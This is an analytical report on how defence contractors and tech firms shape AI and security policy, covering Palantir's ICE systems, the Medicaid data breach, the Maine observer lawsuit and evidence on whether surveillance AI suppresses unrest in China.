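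The final report, published in March 2021, urged the government to double its spending on AI research and development, to $32 billion a year by 2026. It added that "if anything, this report underplays the investments America will need to make". The commissioners then planned to spend six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to put the proposals into effect, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. They particularly wanted the proposals included in the next defence authorisation act.

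Toh and Ayoub report that more than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021, with support from both parties. The commission proposed a committee of senior leaders to oversee the Pentagon's approach to emerging technology, and Inside Defense reported that Schmidt and his co-chair, the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, argued for it before a House subcommittee. The 2021 authorisation act allowed the Pentagon to set up such a committee, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The 2022 act required the defense secretary to tell Congress how the Pentagon would respond to the commission's recommendations, including whether it intended to carry them out, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*.

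This is good evidence that a commission led partly by industry figures shaped the law, but the number 100 calls for caution because it ignores the size of each recommendation. Permission to form a committee counts as much as a billion dollars would. It would also help to know how many recommendations Congress rejected. Many legislators probably agreed with the commission already, since Congress had set it up to promote AI. The best evidence that the commission changed minds would be legislators who had opposed a proposal and came to support it after reading the report or hearing the commissioners.

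The commission's effect on spending is harder to judge. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Warren's office (2022) pointed to $75 million that a Senate defence bill set aside to carry out the commission's recommendations. That is a small fraction of $32 billion, though the commission's work may have led to other spending. The letter also quotes Schmidt saying that the commission helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion". A change that large usually has many supporters, so his remark is weak evidence of what the commission achieved by itself.

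Warren was mainly concerned about Schmidt's investments. Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while Schmidt was chairing the commission. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had known about these investments and whether it had given Schmidt any waivers from the ethics rules.

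Conflict-of-interest rules require members of advisory committees to stay out of "particular matters" that affect their own finances. A call to double national spending on AI may be too general to count, even though it could benefit every AI company Schmidt partly owned. CNBC found no indication that he had broken the rules. He had disclosed his stake in Beacon, an AI logistics company, to the government, but nobody had publicly connected it with his advisory work until shortly before Warren's letter. The government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure from the public, according to *Playing Both Sides*, by the privacy group EPIC.

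Schmidt may also have invested in AI because he sincerely believed it was important. One of his interests gave him a small financial reason to play down the danger from China. In 2019, the year he warned that China had an "autocratic agenda" for AI, his foundation made a $17 million investment that Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* includes among his ties to the Chinese industry.

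The commission ended in 2021, but Schmidt continued its work privately. He founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he describes in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security* as a nonpartisan nonprofit. EPIC reports that Schmidt's fund pays for it and that Work and the commission's executive director helped form it. The commission, as a federal body, had to follow the law on advisory committees, which watchdogs now accuse Project Meridian of breaking. A private organisation can make the same recommendations without holding open meetings.

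### Who pays the think tanks?

Think tanks supply experts to newspapers and congressional hearings, and sometimes help draft laws. Large defence companies gave at least $34.7 million to 50 leading American think tanks between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. The Atlantic Council received $10.2 million, the Center for a New American Security $6.6 million and CSIS $4.1 million. The Quincy Institute campaigns against what it sees as an overly militarised foreign policy, but its figures come from the think tanks' own disclosures.

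The real total is probably higher, because 18 of the 50 think tanks reveal almost nothing about their donors. Others give only a range for each donation, and the researchers counted the lowest figure. For 2024, Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) found $7 million from contractors to 75 think tanks. This is about the yearly average for the earlier group of 50, so the known funding does not seem to be growing. The $7 million is also well below the $11.7 million that Lockheed Martin alone spent on lobbying in 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub.

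Some experts who testify before Congress disclose their funding from contractors. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified at a House hearing on Replicator, the Pentagon's programme for autonomous drones, he disclosed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, all of which had a stake in the subject. Legislators could take that into account, but they often lack such information, because 34 per cent of the think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from institutions that do not name their donors.

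Contractors and research institutes are connected through people as well as money. The Hudson Institute introduced Sankar as its newest trustee at a public event where the host discussed *The Defense Reformation*. The institute's *Mobilize* (2026) advertised another event with him, on rebuilding American industry to "stop World War III". Hudson was open about his position, but these events presented a contractor's argument in the setting of a research institute.

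Journalists often quote think tanks funded by the defence industry. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) found that 85 per cent of think-tank citations in articles about American military involvement in Ukraine went to think tanks with defence-industry funding, seven times as many as went to those that refused it. Journalists rarely mentioned the conflict of interest.

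This does not show that the money made them more prominent. If 80 per cent of the large foreign-policy think tanks took industry money, those think tanks would get about 80 per cent of the citations even if journalists chose at random. Contractors may also prefer to fund think tanks that are already famous or that employ many military experts. A fairer comparison would be between think tanks of similar size with similar numbers of experts.

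It is even harder to show that donations change what think tanks write. The Quincy Institute suggests that funding from contractors and foreign governments might explain why so many think tanks backed the American attack on Iran in February 2026. But three of its main examples, the American Enterprise Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, do not publish their donors, so outsiders cannot compare their funding with their views. Contractors may also fund think tanks that already agree with them, as they do when they donate to politicians.

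Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing a think tank's reports from before and after its first large donation from a contractor. People who did not know about the donation would rate how threatening each report made China sound and how much spending it recommended. If the reports became more hawkish relative to those of similar think tanks that received no contractor money, the donation probably mattered. Researchers would also have to check whether the think tank had hired more hawkish staff before the donation, since that could have attracted the donor.

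### Do the messages change minds?

View counts, citations and donations measure how widely a message spreads, not whether people believe it. The public may be quite sceptical. In a 2022 survey cited by the Quincy Institute, only 48 per cent of Americans said think-tank and policy experts were valuable to society, compared with 60 per cent for lawyers. The main reason for distrust was suspicion of a hidden agenda. But people may find it hard to discount a particular expert's advice if they don't know who funds it.

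An opinion poll cannot isolate contractors' effect on public beliefs. If more Americans begin to fear China, they may be responding to Palantir's warnings, politicians' statements or China's own actions. A poll on Palantir's popularity would mix views of its threat warnings with views of its work for ICE.

An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to read one of three articles: a warning about China signed by a Palantir executive, the same warning signed by a retired officer with no industry ties, or an article about gardening. Everyone would then say how dangerous they thought China was and how much their own country should spend on defence. If the Palantir readers were more worried than the gardening readers, the company's message had an effect. If the officer's readers were more worried still, people were partly discounting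 the company's warning because of its interest. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

The experiment's result would apply only to the public, and officials matter more for most contracts. Officials are unlikely to take part in such an experiment, but they leave records. Researchers could compare what legislators said and how they voted before and after hearing from a contractor, and make the same comparison for similar legislators on other committees. Sankar's unusual phrases, such as "the Great Schism" for the split between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, would make his influence easier to trace. But a legislator who borrows a phrase may already have held the belief, so a changed vote would be better evidence.

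Some companies gain when a threat looks smaller. Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, used tracking links to identify more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. Few disclosed that their posts were advertising. Several of the campaigns promoted Nvidia's interests, including its chip sales to China. Whoever paid for the posts, a company that sells chips to China gains when Americans worry less about China.

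A threat can therefore be real even if the people warning about it profit from the warning. A company that sells fire alarms may be right that a building is dangerous, and may know more about fires than the owner does, but its interest in selling alarms is a good reason to get a second opinion. For instance, auditors with access to the military's stocks and production figures, and no interest in selling it more weapons, could check Sankar's claim about ammunition.

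## How do tools bought for war and borders come to be used on residents?

Palantir began by helping intelligence agencies look for terrorists. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) explains that ICE became a customer in Barack Obama's first term and used the software notably to pursue people-smuggling and drug gangs. In early 2026, according to court filings, an ICE agent used a Palantir-run system to keep a record on a woman in Maine whose spouse had stopped to watch immigration agents. Software that traces a smuggler's associates also works on anyone else's, so its uses depend mostly on the customer and the rules the customer follows.

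### How a data-integration platform works

Gotham, the government version of Palantir's data-integration platform, lets agencies search separate databases together. Nicole Bennett, who studies government data, describes in Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025) how Gotham breaks an agency's records into small pieces and then connects them.

In outline, a platform of this kind first converts each database to a common format, with entries for people, addresses, vehicles, phone numbers and events. It then looks for entries that seem to describe the same thing. If one file has an M. Ruiz born on 4 May 1988 and another has a Maria Ruiz with the same date of birth and phone number, the platform links them as one person. Officials can then search from any starting point, rank the results and act on them, for example by sending a team to an address. They can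 also add notes, which colleagues will find in later searches.

Suppose a town holds these four records, all of them invented:

| Source | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Vehicle register | Maria Ruiz of 12 Elm Street owns a blue Honda |
| Number-plate camera | The blue Honda was outside the church hall on three Tuesday evenings |
| Hall bookings | A tenants' union meets in the hall on Tuesday evenings |
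| Clinic bills | Maria Ruiz now lives at 40 Oak Street |

Together, the records suggest that Ruiz belongs to the tenants' union and reveal where she sleeps, even though the camera log has no names, the hall has no list of members, and the clinic has no record of what she does on Tuesdays. An official can also start from the meeting and look up the owner of every car that was outside on at least two Tuesdays. This produces a rough membership list without the union ever having given one to anyone.

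Without the platform, the official would have had to suspect Ruiz first and then ask four offices about her, and a clerk in any of them could have refused. Bennett writes that searches that once took weeks can now take hours. This helps when the police are looking for a kidnapper's car. But the delay also protected people, though nobody designed it to. Germany's constitutional court has treated this kind of automated analysis as an intrusion in its own right, even when the police already hold the data.

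The link to Ruiz could also be wrong, because her sister may borrow the car on Tuesdays. Even if a platform matches 99 per cent of a million people correctly, it attaches the other 10,000 to somebody else's records.

### Why methods might come home

The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue in their well-known book *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018) that a government can experiment more freely abroad, because the people it controls there cannot vote it out and have little access to its courts. The tools and tactics it develops in foreign wars can then be used at home, which they call a "boomerang effect".

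Some people bring home methods they learned abroad. Ralph Van Deman gathered intelligence on Filipinos who resisted American rule in the early 1900s. He later built up the Army's intelligence service during the First World War, when it spied on Americans, and kept private files on suspected subversives after he retired. Veterans of foreign operations also change how domestic agencies work when they rise to senior posts and bring their habits with them. An agency that expanded for a war may look for work at home when the war ends. War also makes tools cheaper, because once the military has paid to develop a surveillance drone, a police force can buy one for far less than it would have cost to develop.

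The last of these mechanisms fits Palantir best. ICE's main case system has run on Palantir's Gotham software since 2014, according to heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system*, so ICE bought software developed partly with intelligence funding. *Blurring the Line*, an essay by the campaign group Privacy International, says that a military system may make new kinds of mistakes in a civilian setting it was not designed for.

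However, the argument has a selection problem, because Coyne and Hall's main cases (surveillance, militarised policing, drones and torture) were all later used domestically and so cannot show how many other methods stayed abroad. Domestic politics can produce the same result without a foreign war. ICE had used Palantir's software for more than a decade before 2025, and the big change that year was in the government's deportation policy.

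### Military equipment for the police

The best-studied test of the argument is the 1033 programme, which gives the Pentagon's surplus equipment to American police forces. It is named after the section of the defence authorisation act for 1997 in which Congress set it up in its current form. Police have received rifles and armoured vehicles through it, as well as blankets and filing cabinets. It became controversial in 2014, when police in Ferguson, Missouri, confronted protesters with military-style equipment.

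Researchers can't just compare police forces that have a lot of Pentagon equipment with those that have little, because a force may ask for more when crime is rising. In 2017, Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova instead used changes in national military spending, which affect how much surplus the Pentagon has to give away but should have little to do with crime in a particular county. They found that the equipment reduced crime. Matthew Harris and colleagues found fewer assaults on officers and fewer complaints from citizens, with no increase in deaths of suspects. The first Trump administration cited such findings when it lifted Obama's restrictions on the Pentagon's programme in 2017.

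In another 2017 study, by contrast, Casey Delehanty and colleagues found that police in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire killed more people in counties that had received more equipment.

In 2021 two reanalyses found serious faults in the data behind the claim that the equipment reduced crime. Anna Gunderson and colleagues showed that the county-level records were unreliable. When they used better records for individual police agencies, they could not reproduce the fall in crime. Kenneth Lowande examined 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that earlier studies had missed most of the variation in what the police held. He then compared several hundred forces that had to return equipment after Obama restricted the programme in 2015 with forces that kept similar items. Losing the equipment had no detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety.

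The claim that military equipment reduces crime therefore has little support. The finding on police killings is also shaky, because it covers only four states and depends on similar records. Jonathan Mummolo avoided this problem by studying SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that many forces keep for dangerous raids, instead of equipment. In Maryland, police sent these teams more often to areas with more Black residents, even after he allowed for local crime. Nationally, he found no evidence that having a SWAT team made officers safer or reduced violent crime. Survey participants who saw pictures of more heavily armed police also thought less of them.

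Police certainly received military equipment, but its effect on policing is much less clear. These studies measured crime, injuries, deaths and public opinion. They did not test whether protesters, journalists or opposition parties became less able to challenge the government, so they provide little evidence about authoritarian drift. Software should be easier to study than armoured vehicles because it can record every search, but researchers would need access to those records.

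### What Palantir built for ICE

ICE now uses several connected Palantir tools. In *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Feng and Stanley (2026) describe four of them. AFSC (2026), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the contracts, says one of these tools, ELITE, was designed in September 2025.

| Tool | Date | What ICE uses it for |
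|---|---|---|
| Investigative Case Management (ICM) | Palantir has run it since 2014 | Managing cases and searching other agencies' records |
| ImmigrationOS | Contract in April 2025 | Choosing people to arrest, tracking departures and overstayed visas, organising deportations |
| ELITE | September 2025 | Mapping possible targets, with a dossier on each |
| Tip processing | In the government's 2025 list of AI uses | Summarising, sorting and translating tips to ICE |

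ICM is the foundation for the others. It draws on the database of foreign students and on systems at the FBI and the drug and firearms agencies. According to Feng and Stanley, an agent can use it to look up someone's schooling, family, job, phone records and home address. Agents also add their own material, and ICE's training documents include instructions for uploading files from phones seized at the border. According to an ICM funding document, the system includes American citizens as well as immigrants, because citizens can face criminal prosecution.

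ICE added the $30 million for ImmigrationOS to its existing ICM contract, which has grown to more than $145 million without competition. Palantir pointed out in its letter that negotiations on the new work began under the Biden administration. An internal company document that 404 Media obtained describes a three-week "prototyping sprint" at the innovation lab of ICE's investigative arm, after which the two sides expanded the contract. Palantir therefore helped to work out what ICE would buy. This is a normal way to develop software, but it lets a supplier influence what its customer buys without lobbying. Feng and Stanley think a company is more to blame for a tool's effects if it proposed the tool and built it specially for the customer.

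Other agencies that deal mainly with civilians have also hired Palantir. Bennett lists the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the New York police. The Trump administration wants agencies to share more data, and *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects Palantir's work with an executive order against bureaucratic duplication. Removing duplication can save money and spare people filling in the same form twice. It also removes some of the barriers that slowed the searches for Maria Ruiz.

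Congress strengthened one of those barriers, the privacy of tax returns, in the 1970s, after President Nixon had used the IRS against his political enemies. Democratic legislators cited this history in a letter to Palantir (Senate Finance Committee, 2025), after news reports that the company was helping to build a searchable database of taxpayers. Palantir says it is not building a master database for the government. Separately, the IRS gave Homeland Security about 47,000 address records under a 2025 agreement, and Wyden, Whitehouse and colleagues later asked whether anyone had retrieved or destroyed them.

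### The Medicaid file

Court records give more detail on how health data reached ICE and Palantir. More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general sued over an agreement to share Medicaid data with ICE. In December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that health officials could give ICE details such as addresses, dates of birth and immigration status, but only for immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued.

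Officials went beyond those limits within weeks. On 7 January 2026 they sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally, and ICE passed it to Palantir, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). They also sent a file on refugees in Minnesota that included American citizens. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, after the government admitted the errors.

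ICE was supposed to delete the data. In July health officials accidentally sent the January file again, and ICE said it deleted this copy without using it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that about six users still had the original. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not be sure it had found every version.

Palantir has since told NPR that it purged the file (*ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). The attorneys general had asked the government what it did to make sure the file was purged. The government replied that the file had gone to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat and that somebody had deleted it from the chat.

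The court acted as a check by setting limits, stopping the sharing and making officials explain themselves under oath, but it depended heavily on the government to report its own mistakes. The case records establish a serious breach of privacy and a failure to obey a court order, which the government attributes at least partly to accident. They do not show that ICE arrested anybody because of the January file.

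### What the company says, and what agents say

Palantir's main defence is that its customers control their own data. In its privacy statement, Palantir calls itself only a "data processor" when it handles personal data for customers. In its letter to EFF, it says that each customer's copy of the software is separate and that agencies share data only under legal agreements. It describes ELITE as a way to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. It also promises an "indelible audit log", a permanent record of everything users do on the platform.

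ICE agents have described a broader use for ELITE. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, drawing on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, first reported that ICE was using the app to find places where many people it might detain could be living. Feng and Stanley report that, according to agents' testimony, the app's map showed how many people in an area had an "immigration nexus". The term covered anyone who had ever dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens. AFSC reports that ICE used the app to help plan an operation in Oregon in October 2025.

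EFF argues that this evidence contradicts Palantir's letter. It also cites a leaked user guide with instructions to turn off filters to display every target in a "Special Operations" dataset on the map. Palantir's account of what it designed ELITE to do could still be accurate, but the agents' testimony is better evidence of how ICE used it, because they used it themselves and spoke under oath. Palantir accepts in the letter that customers can misuse any software.

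Even ordinary use involves guesswork. ELITE gives each address a confidence score. If a score of 90 means that the address is right nine times out of ten, agents who visit 50 such homes will go to about five wrong addresses. The government promises in its list of AI uses that people will check the results, but someone checking at a desk cannot always tell that a resident has moved.

The audit log could let a supervisor catch and punish an agent who looked up a former girlfriend, but it would help much less if the supervisor had asked for the search. In the tenants' union example, the log would record who looked up the cars outside the hall, but somebody independent would have to read it and have the power to object. The log also covers only what happens on the platform, so it could miss a file sent through a chat program. EFF similarly argues that logs protect people only if they lead to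 changes.

Outsiders have had little success getting that information. Representative Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat who helped lead the congressional inquiry of April 2026, says Homeland Security and ICE have refused to explain how they use the tools (Office of Rep. Goldman). In July the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued for records on the government's use of Palantir's products. In late 2025 some of Palantir's own staff were discussing whether the company should drop the ICE contract if the agency acted outside the law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

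### The observers in Maine

The most direct evidence that ICE has used these systems against critics comes from a lawsuit in Maine. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026), an NPR report, gives the account of Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, and their spouse, Carly Williams. While driving Williams's car to work in Portland in January 2026, Pantos saw masked federal agents and stopped for a few minutes to watch from a distance. Hours later, a man who said he was from Homeland Security phoned Williams and told her that people who did this were going on a "domestic terrorist watch list". In March the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's car, and a border officer asked Williams to describe her own car.

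The government first told the court that a few officers had made empty threats. Its lawyers said in March that the threats were "contrary to DHS policy", according to Mother Jones (2026), and that agents throughout Maine had been reminded of the rules. DHS had emailed the policy to ICE's Boston office only hours before showing the email to the court. The judge refused to issue an emergency order, partly because he could not tell whether the agents had acted on their own.

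The observers' lawyers have since questioned agents and seen internal messages. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), they say that the agent who phoned Williams had also entered her in an investigative database, and that this caused the border stop. They want the court to order the archiving of her records in ICM and a second system, TECS. The same agent tried and failed to create a record on another plaintiff, and labelled other observers "professional protestors".

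The lawyers also say that agents tried to intimidate observers by leading them to their own homes. When one team reported what it was doing, the operation's command centre answered, "Take em home." The department's official witness testified that agents may do this. If the quotations are accurate and in context, they are strong evidence against the claim that only a few officers misbehaved.

This is still one side's case. The public version has important words blacked out, including the label the agent gave Williams. The evidence covers agents from only two of the 24 teams in the operation. The Portland Press Herald asked the court in October to unseal the documents, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).

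ICE and Palantir have both denied having a database of protesters, and this could be literally true. In an April letter to Congress, the acting head of ICE, Todd Lyons, wrote that there was no "separate, standalone database" of people whom agents had encountered but not arrested. He also wrote that ICE keeps information from such encounters as an official government record. If agents put that information in ICM, they can find it again by searching, without a separate list. Williams's case also resembles the mistake about Maria Ruiz. By the couple's account, Pantos was the one who had stopped to watch, but the car led the agent to Williams.

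Critics sometimes overstate Palantir's share of the responsibility. An agent chose to enter Williams in ICM, the case system Palantir runs, and could have done the same in another company's system. Palantir also has no contract with the border agency that stopped her. But the company says it logs all activity on its platforms, so it could help establish who viewed or shared her record, if ICE allowed it. It could also limit such uses in its contracts, as some AI labs have tried to do.

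### Enforcement, abuse and political opposition

When ICE uses a lawfully obtained address to arrest someone with a final deportation order, it is enforcing the law. Many people object to the policy, and the tools let ICE carry it out on a larger scale, but an elected government can enforce immigration law harshly without weakening the checks on itself. Much of the work Palantir says it does for ICE supports this kind of enforcement.

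The sharing of citizens' health records and the treatment of Williams are different, because officials appear to have harmed individuals by going beyond the law. The evidence for this is good. The government admitted the Medicaid errors, and the observers in Maine have testimony from the government's own witness, although the judge has yet to decide what it proves.

Political opposition weakens when critics in general become less able to organise, report or vote. The evidence that this is happening is suggestive but thin. Williams and Pantos have stopped observing immigration agents, and the other two named plaintiffs have cut back or taken precautions. Four people are too few to show a national effect, but other lawsuits describe similar behaviour by agents elsewhere. EPIC's *Mother Jones* (2026) reports that the privacy group and three observers sued in July over an alleged secret policy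 of keeping records on protesters. A complaint quoted by Common Dreams alleges that agents in Chicago routinely scanned people's faces, and that agents in Minneapolis led observers to the observers' own homes so often that the practice got a name. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, has confirmed that his department used facial recognition on people outside a New Jersey detention centre where protesters had gathered.

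Critics of ICE are still protesting, suing and obtaining documents. Joffe-Block reports that many of the criminal cases against activists have ended in dismissal or acquittal. The Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November. This suggests that any chilling effect has not yet stopped the opposition from operating, though one may still exist, since people who stayed at home are hard to count.

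Homeland Security's SAVE program was once used mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the department rebuilt it, and the administration then tried to run state voter rolls through it to look for non-citizens. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled in June 2026 that the overhaul was illegal and threatened "the sacred right to vote", according to Kansas Press Association's *Trump ‘trampled’ voter privacy by feeding info into Homeland Security system* (2026). SAVE is separate from the systems that Palantir runs for ICE. Fortune found that Palantir also has a contract with the citizenship agency, which operates SAVE, but Palantir would not describe the work. The contract alone is not evidence that the company helped with voter checks.

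Removing non-citizens from voter rolls is lawful, and a more accurate database could help with it. But faulty matches could also remove citizens, or a government could use the lists selectively. Three weeks before the midterms, the administration's effort to collect voters' data from the states had mostly failed, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

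## Does surveillance AI help rulers keep power?

The Maine lawsuit doesn't show whether surveillance tools weaken opposition in general. A better test would compare what people did next in many places that bought different amounts of the same technology at different times. This is possible in China because local police forces buy facial-recognition software separately and the finance ministry keeps a database of the contracts.

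*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses the database for the most direct test so far of the control loop between surveillance tools and weakened checks on rulers. It examines whether unrest leads the police to buy AI, whether the AI reduces later unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

### Counting unrest and contracts

The unrest figures come from GDELT, a project that uses software to pick out events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of leader, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

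Beraja and colleagues matched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. They found 28,023 AI contracts with police forces and other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

The data cover each prefecture, usually a city and the area around it, by quarter. The average prefecture had 2.4 episodes of unrest and 1.7 police AI contracts per quarter, but some had far more.

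### Does unrest lead the police to buy AI?

Beraja and colleagues first compared each prefecture with itself over time, after allowing for nationwide trends. When a prefecture had about 18 more episodes of unrest, it had roughly 0.7 more police AI contracts in the next quarter. An increase of 18 episodes would be exceptional in most prefectures. It equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies, and the increase in contracts equals about 0.20 standard deviations.

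The timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher before it, rose most in the quarter afterwards and then fell back. But something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. For instance, the closure of a large factory might lead to protests and more thefts, and the police might buy the software to catch thieves.

To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrumental variable, an outside cause of unrest. China is too varied for rain alone to predict unrest well, so they took 18 weather measurements, including thunder, visibility and air pressure. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure that discards predictors that add little, to find the combinations that best predicted unrest. They also let the effect of the weather depend on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because the weather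 makes little difference when nobody is planning to protest.

They then looked only at the part of unrest that the weather predicted. It also led to more police AI in the next quarter, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. These published estimates come from a single random division of the data. When the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times, the middle estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison. The effect still looks real, but 0.24 is probably the better estimate of its size.

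The police also seem to have intended to use the AI they bought. After unrest, they acquired more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software needs. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

### Does the AI reduce unrest?

Unrest leads the police to buy AI, so the prefectures with the most unrest would have the most of it. Comparing them with prefectures that have little police AI would be misleading, because the AI might appear to cause protests.

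Beraja and colleagues instead compared how different places responded to the same kind of weather. Suppose a spell of weather would add four episodes of unrest in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI. They estimate that it would add about three in a prefecture where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI, and fewer than two if the prefecture also had more cameras. Cameras without the software had no such effect.

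The main results on unrest are below, in standard deviations. Each range covers versions of the calculation that adjust for different local conditions, such as income and population.

| Relationship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Unrest and police AI contracts in the next quarter, simple comparison | about 0.20 |
| The same, using the weather | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Unrest and police camera purchases, simple comparison | 0.42 to 0.44 |
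| The same, using the weather | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Effect of protest-prone weather on unrest, with average police AI | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Change in that effect with one standard deviation more police AI | −0.23 to −0.27 |
| Change in that effect with one standard deviation more AI and cameras combined | −0.57 to −0.66 |

The evidence that AI reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. Two of the four estimates for AI alone narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent standard for ruling out chance. In average weather, extra police AI made almost no difference to unrest, and prefectures with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest, probably because restless places buy more equipment. The study therefore shows that AI dampens unrest when conditions favour unrest, not that places with more AI are calmer overall.

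Another problem is that the police choose how much AI to buy. A prefecture with plenty of AI might have a capable, modern government that gives people less to protest about. If so, AI bought by local hospitals, schools and public banks should also be associated with less unrest, but Beraja and colleagues found no significant association. Neither a prefecture's past unrest nor its leaders' prospects of promotion changed how it responded to the weather. Controlling for the number of police recruits made almost no difference to the result.

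These checks rule out several other explanations, but not everything a worried government might do when it buys the software. For example, it could also recruit informers or pay off workers who have lost their wages, and either might reduce protests even if the AI had no effect. It would be more convincing to compare police forces that ordered the same system in the same month, if a parts shortage made some of them wait a year for delivery.

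### Could the data be misleading?

GDELT counts only events that journalists report. If police forces that buy AI also put pressure on local journalists, recorded unrest would fall even if just as many people were protesting. Beraja and colleagues point out that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the GDELT counts are close to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats separately, although censors presumably care more about some of these than others. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it, because a match in the overall number of events doesn't show that reporting didn't fall in the places with the most AI.

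The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot observe why the police were buying, so they call a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it after a quarter with above-median unrest. Some of these contracts must have been for catching thieves or managing traffic. Mislabelling them would probably shrink the measured difference between political and ordinary contracts rather than create one.

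A harder question is whether the weather also affects police purchases directly. A flood might bring people onto the streets to complain about the official response, and also lead the police to buy cameras to watch the damaged areas. Beraja and colleagues found that allowing for changes in local income and government revenue made little difference. The weather by itself also did not predict AI purchases, which is reassuring.

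But the weather by itself did not predict unrest well either. The method relies heavily on combining local weather with unrest elsewhere in China, which makes it less like a random experiment than a simple comparison of wet and dry days would be. The results could be misleading if places where the weather favoured protest during a tense period also had other reasons to buy AI at that time. Nobody has shown that they did, but this possibility is harder to rule out than a direct effect of rain on police budgets.

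Finally, the main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts signed by provincial and central governments. This matters most for Xinjiang, where the provincial government signed almost 40 per cent of the police AI contracts. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes a system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. The estimates in *AI-tocracy* are therefore a better guide to ordinary Chinese cities than to Xinjiang, where surveillance is most intrusive.

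### What the companies gain

Two years after winning politically motivated contracts, the companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts, so the police do not seem to have simply picked companies that were already doing well.

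Beraja and colleagues think the contracts help companies by bringing in money and giving them access to police data, such as street camera video, to train their software. Companies that won police contracts in places with unrest improved their output more than companies that won other government contracts in similar places. This suggests the benefit came from working with the police in particular, not just from having a government customer.

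The exact size of the gain is uncertain. *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a summary of the 2021 draft written by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, put it at about three extra government products and four commercial ones. The published article put it at about three and a half and five. These figures count registered software without measuring its quality, and the researchers describe most of the new products as small inventions that did not greatly advance the technology.

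The winning companies were also about three times as likely to begin exporting as companies with other government contracts. But only about 1 per cent of those with politically motivated contracts sold abroad between 2014 and 2021, so the result depends on a small number of companies.

### Is this a control loop?

The study supports the control loop but leaves some of its links unproven. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, and the AI reduces unrest. On their own, these two effects would tend to slow purchases, because the police in a calmer city have less reason to buy more. The process reinforces itself only if each round of purchases makes the next more attractive. Beraja and colleagues argue that this happens because police contracts lead to better products, which strengthen the government further. They show that the companies produce more software, but not that the newer software is better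 at suppressing unrest or that the police buy more because it has improved.

Public protest is also only one check on a government. China's courts and legislature had little power over the Communist Party before facial recognition existed, so the study provides no evidence on whether such tools would weaken independent courts or an elected parliament elsewhere.

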